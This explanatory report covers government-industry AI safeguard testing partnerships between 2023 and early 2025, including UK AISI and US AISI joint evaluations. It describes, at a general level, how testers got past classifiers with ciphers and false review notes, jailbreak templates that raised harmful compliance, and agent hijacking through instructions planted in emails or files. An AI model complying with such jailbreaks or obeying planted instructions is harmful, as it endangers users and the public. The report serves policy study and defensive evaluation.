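# Government-industry collaboration on AI safeguards: how voluntary testing partnerships have developed since 2023

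## What safeguards are, who tests them and what makes the testing voluntary

Since 2023, a few of the companies that build the most capable AI models have let government scientists test those models and try to break the protections around them. The companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre in the US Department of Commerce do most of this work. The American centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026. When the testing began, no general law in either country required the companies to take part. They took part voluntarily, on terms they worked out with the governments.

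Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse of an AI system. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts them by function. System safeguards prevent people who already have access to the system from getting harmful behaviour from it. Access safeguards keep people who would misuse the system from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the protection effective over time. The paper does not cover security measures against theft of the model.

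### How a harmful request passes through a deployed system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help making a disease-causing virus spread more easily. Developers arrange their defences differently, but on a service with a full set of them, the message first reaches an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scans incoming text and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Disguised requests can get past it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers got past early versions of the company's classifiers with ciphers, swapped characters and notes falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material.

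If the message gets through, it reaches the main model. Developers train their models to decline requests like this one, and the models usually do. But refusal is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule, so an unusual framing can lead the model to answer. For example, the user might present the question as fiction or bury it in a long technical task. A method of getting round safeguards in this way is called a jailbreak.

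An output classifier then checks the answer. This is easier in one respect, because the classifier can judge the text regardless of the pretext the user gave. It can still miss harmful material that is encoded or split into fragments that each look harmless.

Behind these layers, automated systems and sometimes staff monitor traffic for signs of misuse, including across a user's conversations. Monitoring may catch a pattern that no single message reveals, though often only after the answer has gone out. It also depends on having access to all the content. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) acknowledges that UK AISI found configuration faults in the company's products that could let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation.

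The last layer is the account ban, although a banned user can try to open another account. Someone developing a jailbreak fails repeatedly before succeeding, and OpenAI reasons that the flags from those failures would probably lead to a ban eventually. Bans are therefore more effective against people who develop new attacks than against those who copy a finished method and need to use it only once.

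Testers examine the layers separately to locate weaknesses. They also test them together, because components that work properly alone can fail when they interact, according to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. Most of these layers apply only when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the classifiers, monitoring or bans.

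### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Public evaluators run two kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses its capability tests for misuse on chemistry, biology and hacking, where it believes the harm could be especially large. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get harmful help past a model's defences. The British government planned for both from the start. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed dangerous capabilities and the limits of safeguards as separate priorities. It described the safeguards of the day as "unable to prevent determined actors from misusing today's AI systems".

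A developer can argue that a system is safe because the model lacks dangerous capabilities, or because safeguards contain the capabilities it has. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, from August 2025, describes a shift from the first argument to the second. Until about May of that year, companies had said that their models had no dangerous capabilities. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology. Once a developer has said that, its case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards.

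Yet nobody has settled how good a safeguard must be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. UK AISI partly addresses this by having the developer write down a requirement first. For example, a usage policy under which users "are not allowed" to carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should preferably also state which attackers it has in mind, because defences that stop a curious amateur may not stop a skilled and well-funded team. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence on them, plans regular retests because new jailbreaks keep appearing, and argues that all this is enough to meet the requirement.

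Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Red teams most want to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. An ordinary jailbreak may yield only one answer, but a person trying to build a weapon would have dozens of questions, many prompted by earlier answers, and would need a method that kept working.

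Red teams also ask for a version of the model with no defences, or for a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. These versions help in capability tests because, when an ordinary model gives a useless reply to a question about toxins, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. In its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST noted that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for this kind of work.

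Safeguard testers use the helpful-only model as a baseline. A jailbroken model sometimes appears to comply but gives a vague or garbled answer, and testers can compare that answer with what the same model produces without safeguards. Anthropic says testers can also develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. Lending out a helpful-only model is risky, however, because it would be far more useful to a malicious user than the public product.

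### The two public evaluators

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute within DSIT in November 2023. The institute made the existing Frontier AI Taskforce permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, with a narrower remit. The minister responsible wrote in the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* that it would study the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 the government divided DSIT's functions among other departments, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

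The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after the president's October 2023 executive order on AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into CAISI. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the change, the secretary complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

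The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the government's term, as Leong (2026) reported at the end of September in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still includes establishing "voluntary agreements" with developers.

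At first, neither body could block a release or compel a company to hand over a model. In Britain, DSIT's founding paper said that the institute was "not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions and that its tests would not certify any system as safe. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to submit models for testing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to send models to US government* noted at the time that the institute could neither punish a company for withholding a model nor withdraw a model that failed. By May 2026 Congress had still not given the US centre a permanent legal basis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

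In a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether testers get a model, which version they get and when. It also decides what to do about the results. If the testers find a serious flaw, they can report it to the company and to their own government, but they cannot order the company to act.

### Pledges, memoranda and research agreements

The loosest form of commitment is a public pledge, in which a company announces what it will do and the government has usually promised nothing in return. Anyone can compare the company's conduct with its pledge, and the main pressure to keep it is the embarrassment of being caught breaking it. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page, for instance, lists the company's promises and names UK AISI and CAISI among the outside organisations that have tested its models.

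A memorandum of understanding is usually not enforceable in court. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed three in 2025, with Anthropic in February (*Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*), OpenAI in July (*Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*) and Google DeepMind in December (*Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*). All three contain a nearly identical sentence stating that the memorandum is voluntary, not legally binding and "without prejudice" to binding agreements. The last phrase leaves room for separate binding contracts, for example on secrecy.

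The text of the agreement with Google DeepMind is the fullest. It runs for 36 months and includes joint research and "priority technical access" for UK AISI to the company's frontier (most advanced) models. It doesn't define "priority", list the models or set a minimum period of access before release, so a company could comply while giving testers a lot of access or fairly little.

These memoranda also cover commercial matters, so ministers were seeking business with the same companies whose products government scientists were testing. The one with OpenAI covers AI in public services and possible investment in British data centres, and the institute appears only in its last section. Google DeepMind's includes a possible version of the company's Gemini models for government departments, and an assurance that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for public contracts.

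American practice is similar in form. A spokesperson told Axios that the government's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding) (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

A research agreement can go further, because it is often a contract that specifies what each side contributes, who may use the results and what must stay secret. A party that breaks it may face legal consequences. One American type is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which federal laboratories use for joint work with outsiders. CAISI has signed one with the non-profit organisation OpenMined, according to NIST. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a company that dislikes the experience can decline to sign another.

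Evaluators and developers probably cooperate more because they need each other than because of their written agreements. An evaluator that leaked a trade secret could expect to lose access to unreleased models, and a developer that withdrew from testing would give lawmakers a reason to make it compulsory.

### What each side gains

The most concrete gain for developers is expertise. Anthropic credits governments with deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which few private testers can match. The company also runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. In its experience, these produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses. Developers also gain credibility. OpenAI lists trust in its systems and wider adoption of AI among the benefits.

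Governments gain knowledge they could not easily get otherwise. When the British institute opened, the companies that made advanced models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Officials also argued in DSIT's paper that some tests need very sensitive national security knowledge that only governments can bring. They gave the institute the mission of sparing the country "surprise" from sudden advances, and early access directly serves that aim. NIST reported that by May 2026 CAISI had evaluated advanced models that the public still could not use. UK AISI's staff say in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that they work with developers both to inform governments about the risks and to help companies strengthen their systems.

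Nearly all of these descriptions come from the parties themselves, who have reasons to present the partnership as a success. The credibility a developer gains is justified only if the testers saw enough to find serious faults and were free to report them. That depends on access, confidentiality and independence. Access covers how much of a model and its safeguards the developer opens to the testers, and how long before release. Confidentiality covers what the testers may tell the public and who decides what they leave out. Independence concerns whether the testers can deliver unwelcome findings when they rely on companies for access and on ministers for money and instructions.

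## 2023 to mid-2024: developers promise access before any agreement exists

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. Early access implies seeing a model before the public does, while priority access could mean little more than a better place in the queue. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted at the time that nobody had made clear what the companies would share. The government also could not have done much with the access yet. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, recalled that the science department employed a single AI researcher that June.

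### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. They agreed to give particular attention to whether a model made it easier to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to find and exploit flaws in software.

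"External" meant anyone outside the company. The text mentions independent experts but no government tester, so a developer could choose its own contractor and still meet the commitment. In a separate commitment, companies said they would "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The Associated Press observed that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, in a story PBS published as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

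The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. This excluded every model then on the market and any new model that only matched the best existing ones.

The administration's summary of the commitments differed slightly from the full text on when testing would happen. The summary, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) quoted, promised testing of systems "before their release". The full text required red-teaming for all major public releases in scope but did not specify when. A company whose model did badly would have to report the results of its adversarial testing, but it had not promised to delay the launch. The administration called the commitments a first step and wrote that new laws would have to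 follow.

President Biden's executive order that October went further in one respect. It required companies developing powerful models to disclose their safety test results, according to an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US and UK jointly commit to safety testing AI models*. The government could receive these results without running any tests of its own.

### Bletchley Park

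The British government wanted to run its own tests. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it encouraged developers to publish their safety policies (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). On 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, ten countries, the European Union and the leaders of ten AI companies endorsed a statement on testing.

In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test "the next generation" of models and said that tests should take place before and after deployment. They didn't name a model, set a number of days, describe the kind of access testers would need or agree on what should follow a bad result.

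Sunak described the same event in much firmer terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably become necessary but wanted to move quickly without laws for the time being.

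For the launch of UK AISI, the UK government collected friendly but not very specific statements from seven of the companies. Anthropic's chief executive looked forward to "partnering closely", and Meta's head of global affairs hoped to help develop workable benchmarks. None of the seven promised to hand over a model before release.

The statement's wording on jurisdiction was another difficulty for Britain. Governments recognised a role in making sure that outsiders test models "developed within their countries". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft are American. For those four, Britain had to rely on goodwill and on the statement's looser language about governments working together.

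Later accounts differ on how many companies had made promises. The statement lists ten names, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. Hogarth wrote of nine companies a few months later, and journalists and researchers usually referred to four.

### The access dispute of spring 2024

On 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that UK AISI had started pre-deployment testing on "models from leading AI companies". According to China Daily's account of a Financial Times story that month, the companies were uneasy and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. People close to the companies pointed out that no law obliged them to change or delay a product because of the tests, and urged the institute to work faster.

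MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* reports that the government replied that it would share findings with developers as appropriate and would "expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". It also reports that Google DeepMind confirmed it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

UK AISI answered some of the companies' questions in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published on 9 February 2024. It would choose models by their likely risk, using the computing power used in training and the expected breadth of access as rough guides. It would publish a "select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary or security-sensitive material. As in its founding paper, developers kept control of release decisions. The new paper did not specify how long a test would last, the information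 companies with launch dates most needed.

In late April, Politico reported that three of the four big developers that had agreed to open their systems had not yet done so, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) recounts. Politico named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without first giving UK AISI a chance to test them. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. His objection was practical, and he did not deny that the company had agreed to something.

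The evidence on who had shared what by May 2024 is thin but mostly consistent. Google DeepMind had given access. The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, again summarising the Financial Times, mentions Gemini Ultra, which was then unreleased. The public evidence on the other three companies comes almost entirely from Politico. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI, repeated the three-out-of-four figure on 17 May, but it cited recent reporting and did not claim independent knowledge. It also listed Microsoft, not Meta, among the four companies that had promised access.

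UK AISI did not publish a list that would have settled the matter. In the fourth progress report, Hogarth described "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing, but the only completed example was one unnamed frontier model. That single example is hard to reconcile with the impression February's announcement had given.

Access widened afterwards. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it on testing their most advanced models. The institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024), but it is unclear from that total how many it saw before release. The government was still withholding details in January 2026, when a member of parliament asked which companies had given early access to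 their latest models. The minister declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The three companies fell short of what Sunak announced at Bletchley, but they probably did not breach the published statement. It recognised the importance of collaboration without committing anyone to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

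### UK AISI's first published results

The institute published its first test results just before the next summit, in Seoul. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covers five large language models that were already available to the public, so the tests did not depend on the disputed access. The institute tested the models in April 2024 and identified them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It did not explain why. The most likely reason is that it was still asking the same companies for unreleased models and did not want to embarrass them. As a result, customers could not tell which product had done worst, though each developer received the detailed findings on its own model.

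Three of the four sets of tests measured capability:

- In hacking, the models attempted exercises in which the solver must find a hidden string of text. The best solved more than half of 83 problems written for high-school students but made little headway on 12 university-level ones.
- In chemistry and biology, they answered more than 600 privately written questions. Most did about as well as human experts with doctorates or relevant work experience, who had web access and up to an hour per question.
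- As agents, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer, Purple and Blue finished 20 to 40% of tasks that would take a skilled engineer less than an hour. No model finished a longer task.

The fourth set tested the safeguards of four of the models. Researchers first asked them harmful questions directly, using a public collection and a private one. Most of the models usually refused, although Green complied with up to 28% of the private questions. The researchers then built one attack for each model. Some attacks inserted the question into a prepared template, and others rewrote it in a few steps that a second model could automate. The researchers tuned each attack on a small set of questions and measured it on others to check that it worked generally. With five attempts allowed, every model complied at least once on almost every question.

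The researchers also checked whether the attacks made the answers worse. They asked harmless questions on similar subjects with and without the attack and found no substantial drop in accuracy. This suggests that the attacks did not make the models noticeably less competent, though the evidence is indirect because nobody graded the harmful answers for correctness.

Before Bletchley, the institute's researchers and the company Faculty AI had already found that basic prompting could break a model's safeguards immediately, and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took only a couple of hours. The May tests measured this weakness in a way that the institute could repeat on later models. They covered only some of the defences in use in early 2024. The researchers sent ordinary queries through the developers' standard interfaces and listed other layers of safeguards as future work.

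### Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day after the results, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The group was broader than the one at Bletchley and included Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu.ai. Computer Weekly asked the British science department whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over access. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

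The Seoul commitments were a real advance in setting out what should follow a bad result. Under the text preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, defining the thresholds beyond which a model's risks became intolerable. If it could not bring the risks below those thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". However, each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them. Many companies published frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later graded those of twelve developers.

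The commitments companies made at Seoul were weaker on government testing than those made at Bletchley. Companies would consider results from outside evaluators, including their home governments, "as appropriate", and would explain "how, if at all," governments and others took part in assessing their models. A company that gave no government access to its models could comply by saying so. The text defined a home government as that of the country where a company has its headquarters. None of the 16 original signatories had its headquarters in Britain, since Google signed as a single American company. Britain therefore had no special claim on any of them, although it had done the most to build a public evaluator.

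### Why the promises needed terms

The promises did give UK AISI time and contacts, and it used both. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, plans for an office in San Francisco and an agreement with its American counterpart to make their testing compatible. It had also released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use.

The two sides had also found a tolerable way to run tests, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets the tester send prompts to a model that stays on the developer's computers. This protects the model, which developers feared might leak before release, but it also sends the test questions through the developer's systems. The institute kept its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model to pass. Anthropic now gives eligible outside evaluators settings that prevent it from storing the content.

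The Ada Lovelace Institute thought such access was too limited because testers could not inspect the training data. It also warned that a developer might submit one version of a model for testing and release another, and that even small changes could alter the model's behaviour. Testers had no grounds to complain about either problem if a pledge specified neither the version nor the depth of access.

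It proposed legislation with powers to compel access and to block unsafe releases, arguing that testing is only meaningful when someone can refuse approval. The events of that spring support the case for compelling access better than the case for blocking releases. UK AISI visibly lacked access on a predictable timetable, but a contract could supply that too, provided the developer was willing to sign. Blocking powers would deal with a developer that gave access, received a bad result and launched anyway. No such case came to light in this period, but UK AISI had published nothing from its pre-release testing, so outsiders had no way to spot one.

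## August 2024 to early 2025: written agreements and the first joint tests

Less than two months after the dispute over access became public, UK AISI had tested an unreleased Anthropic model, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which launched in June 2024. It then shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) under a partnership the two institutes had signed in April, as MeriTalk reported. US AISI announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August.

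### What the August 2024 agreements provided

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memorandums as not legally binding. The official account of the terms is a short NIST announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. US AISI would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The two sides would research how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

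Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda themselves. Outsiders therefore do not know:

- which models count as "major"
- how long before a launch the testers receive a model
- whether the companies must supply helpful-only versions or details of their safeguards
- who decides what the testers may publish
- whether a company must respond to a finding.

In the first tests, Anthropic went beyond its public product at least once by giving US AISI access to an unreleased, helpful-only version of Claude. According to Axios, the government had renegotiated both agreements by May 2026.

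The companies signed when California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). Both companies could now point to voluntary testing as an alternative to regulation, though nothing public shows that the bill prompted the agreements. Jack Clark of Anthropic had told Politico that spring that pre-release testing was hard to carry out. He now welcomed rigorous testing "before widespread deployment", as quoted by Waters in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*.

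### The two joint tests

The institutes published reports on two joint tests that autumn and winter. The first covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and appeared four weeks after Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. The second covered OpenAI's o1 and appeared two weeks after its release on 5 December. Both reports named the models, unlike UK AISI's results in May. The outcome of UK AISI's earlier test of Gemini Ultra emerged only in January 2025, when TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cited two people who said it had found no significant new risks.

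In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said only that they had tested the model during "a limited period of access". They used almost the same words about o1 and did not say how many days either period lasted. Each institute ran its own tests and helped the other interpret the results. For Claude, they tested biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards, and compared it with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, they dropped the safeguard tests and added the upgraded Claude to the comparison models.

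In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, then ran each command the model proposed and returned the result, until the model finished or reached its step limit. Staff first practised on separate tasks so they could fix faults in their set-up that might have lowered the model's performance.

The table gives the main scores. "Ten tries" means the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Each ± figure is one standard error, roughly the spread of scores across the tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. It indicates how much a score might have changed if the testers had picked other tasks of the same kind. Where there is no ± figure, the institutes showed the uncertainty on charts or did not state it for that total.

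| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges, ten tries (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Same challenges, average single try (US) | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level, ten tries (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level, ten tries (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
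| Improving machine-learning models, 100% = best human result (US) | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These figures are for models that developers have long since surpassed, and most of the gaps were too small to be meaningful even at the time. An "apprentice" in the British scheme has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience, and only 14 tasks in the Claude test were at that level. The upgraded Claude's lead of 36% to 29% therefore amounts to one extra task.

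The o1 model solved every public hacking challenge that any other model solved, plus three that no other model did, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts. Because every model faced the same challenges, this is better evidence of a real difference than the totals, whose margins of error overlapped. No model in either test solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

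UK AISI withheld its biology results, so the published ones come only from US AISI. US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared the models' answers with those of human experts. Both models did worse than the experts on planning DNA cloning, on laboratory protocols and on reading scientific figures, and about as well on reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, Claude slightly outscored the experts when it had suitable software, and o1 came close to them. US AISI also rewrote some of the sequence questions for o1 so that it had to produce its own answers. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had gained some marks by eliminating wrong options.

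A particular weakness of the o1 results is that OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. On a set of British tasks with possibly faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The early version's defects may explain much of that gap. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) made no claims about other versions of the model in the o1 report.

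The upgraded Claude appears in both reports. Its score for improving machine-learning models fell from 57% in November to 49% in December, while its score on the British apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% to 46%. Between the two reports, US AISI had given the agents more attempts and more steps, and the December tests used the public version of Claude. These changes of eight and ten points are about as large as most of the differences between models in the table. The o1 report also gives inconsistent figures for o1 on the apprentice-level tasks, with 46% in the opening summary of its hacking results but 36% in the detailed results. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 36%.

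### Getting past Claude's safeguards

In the safeguard tests on Claude, the institutes mostly reused existing attacks, several of them public, with little or no adaptation to the new model.

US AISI sent harmful requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, drugs and other illegal activities. The helpful-only Claude graded the answers from 1, for no help, to 5, for an exceptional answer. An ordinary model might have refused to grade the worst answers. To calibrate the grader, staff compared its scores with their own on 50 answers. Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1, but under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

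UK AISI took an attack its staff had designed for the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and applied it unchanged to the upgraded one. On a public set of harmful requests, the old model complied 98.7% of the time and the new one 77.8%. With five attempts at each request, the new model's rate rose to 97.8%. As in the May tests, the attack barely affected accuracy on harmless questions, which was 60.6% without it and 60.1% with it. A different attack, aimed at Claude working as an agent, raised compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

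The upgrade had not made Claude consistently safer. UK AISI tried two other public attacks, and one worked better on the new model than on the old one, while the other worked less well.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions. Both institutes tested only the safeguards built into the system and noted that developers have other ways of preventing misuse. They also said the weakness was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, was more alarmed and said the findings on biology and safeguards showed "significant shortcomings". The group had a point about the safeguards, since the weakness matters even if every developer shares it. The biology results are less alarming, because Claude scored below the experts on most of the questions.

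The institutes did not give OpenAI's safeguards comparable scrutiny. The version of o1 they tested still lacked some of the protections planned for public release, so testing its safeguards would have revealed little about the public version.

### What a short test can establish

A success in a short test is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a model solves a hacking challenge, or an attack gets past a safeguard, the ability or the weakness exists. If the model fails, the testers may have run out of time before finding the right prompt or tools. UK AISI acknowledged that it did not have enough time to find the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. The institutes expected ordinary users to find ways to get more out of both models, and to bypass Claude's safeguards more thoroughly than the testers had. They had also spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to hire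 people for the same tasks.

For these reasons, the capability scores are closer to minimums than to estimates of what the models could do. But a model may have seen public test questions during its training, which would inflate its score. UK AISI found that Claude did slightly worse on the institute's private hacking tasks than on the public ones, but it had too few tasks to tell whether training exposure was the cause.

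Comparison with other models makes up for some of these problems. If a new model performs much like models that have been on sale for months, its release probably adds little danger, whatever the absolute scores mean. That reasoning holds only while each model is only slightly more capable than the last. The comparison was also not quite neutral, because in the first test the staff had deliberately tuned their agents to work well with Claude, to reduce the chance of missing a jump in its abilities.

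Exam results are also weak evidence of real harm. US AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities in biology would translate into risk. It recommended studies in which people attempt laboratory tasks with help from a model. These studies take far longer than a set of multiple-choice questions.

More time would probably have helped. TechBriefly (2025) reported that eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, complained that they now had days for evaluations that would normally take several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and they found concerning capabilities only after two months. These complaints were about OpenAI's testing in general, and the government's own timetable remains secret. Even a published access date can mislead, because access seven days before a launch does not imply seven days of testing, as miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety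 Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. They called the findings preliminary and partial, and noted that a later version of the same model might behave differently. After the Claude test, they said they planned more extensive testing once the model was released.

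### Whether the tests changed either release

The institutes gave each company their initial findings before its launch. They did not report any delay, retraining or new safeguard as a result, and no public evidence from the companies shows one either. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, which accompanied the release, mentions the joint testing as part of the company's work with external experts.

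The Claude release comes close to the case that supporters of blocking powers had worried about. Government testers routinely got past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic launched it anyway. If the initial findings included the safeguard results, Anthropic knew about the weakness before the launch. But the company had no agreed standard to meet, rival models had similar weaknesses, and Claude's capabilities were close to those of products already on sale. A regulator with the power to stop the launch might well have allowed it.

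The advice may still have influenced later models in ways that nobody disclosed. Public evidence of specific fixes came later, from longer collaborations. In September 2025, NIST cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of concrete security improvements (NIST, 2025). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's work with UK AISI that summer included ChatGPT Agent.

### Hijacking AI agents

US AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet again after its release, this time to study agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in an email, file or website that a user's AI agent is likely to read, and the agent follows them. The user is the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Agents are vulnerable because they usually receive their legitimate instructions and the outside material as one combined input, with no firm boundary between the two.

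US AISI published the study, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, on 17 January 2025, and it now appears under the centre's later name, CAISI. The researchers started from AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. Each test pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task hidden in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes the original framework as having 97 user tasks and 629 such test cases.

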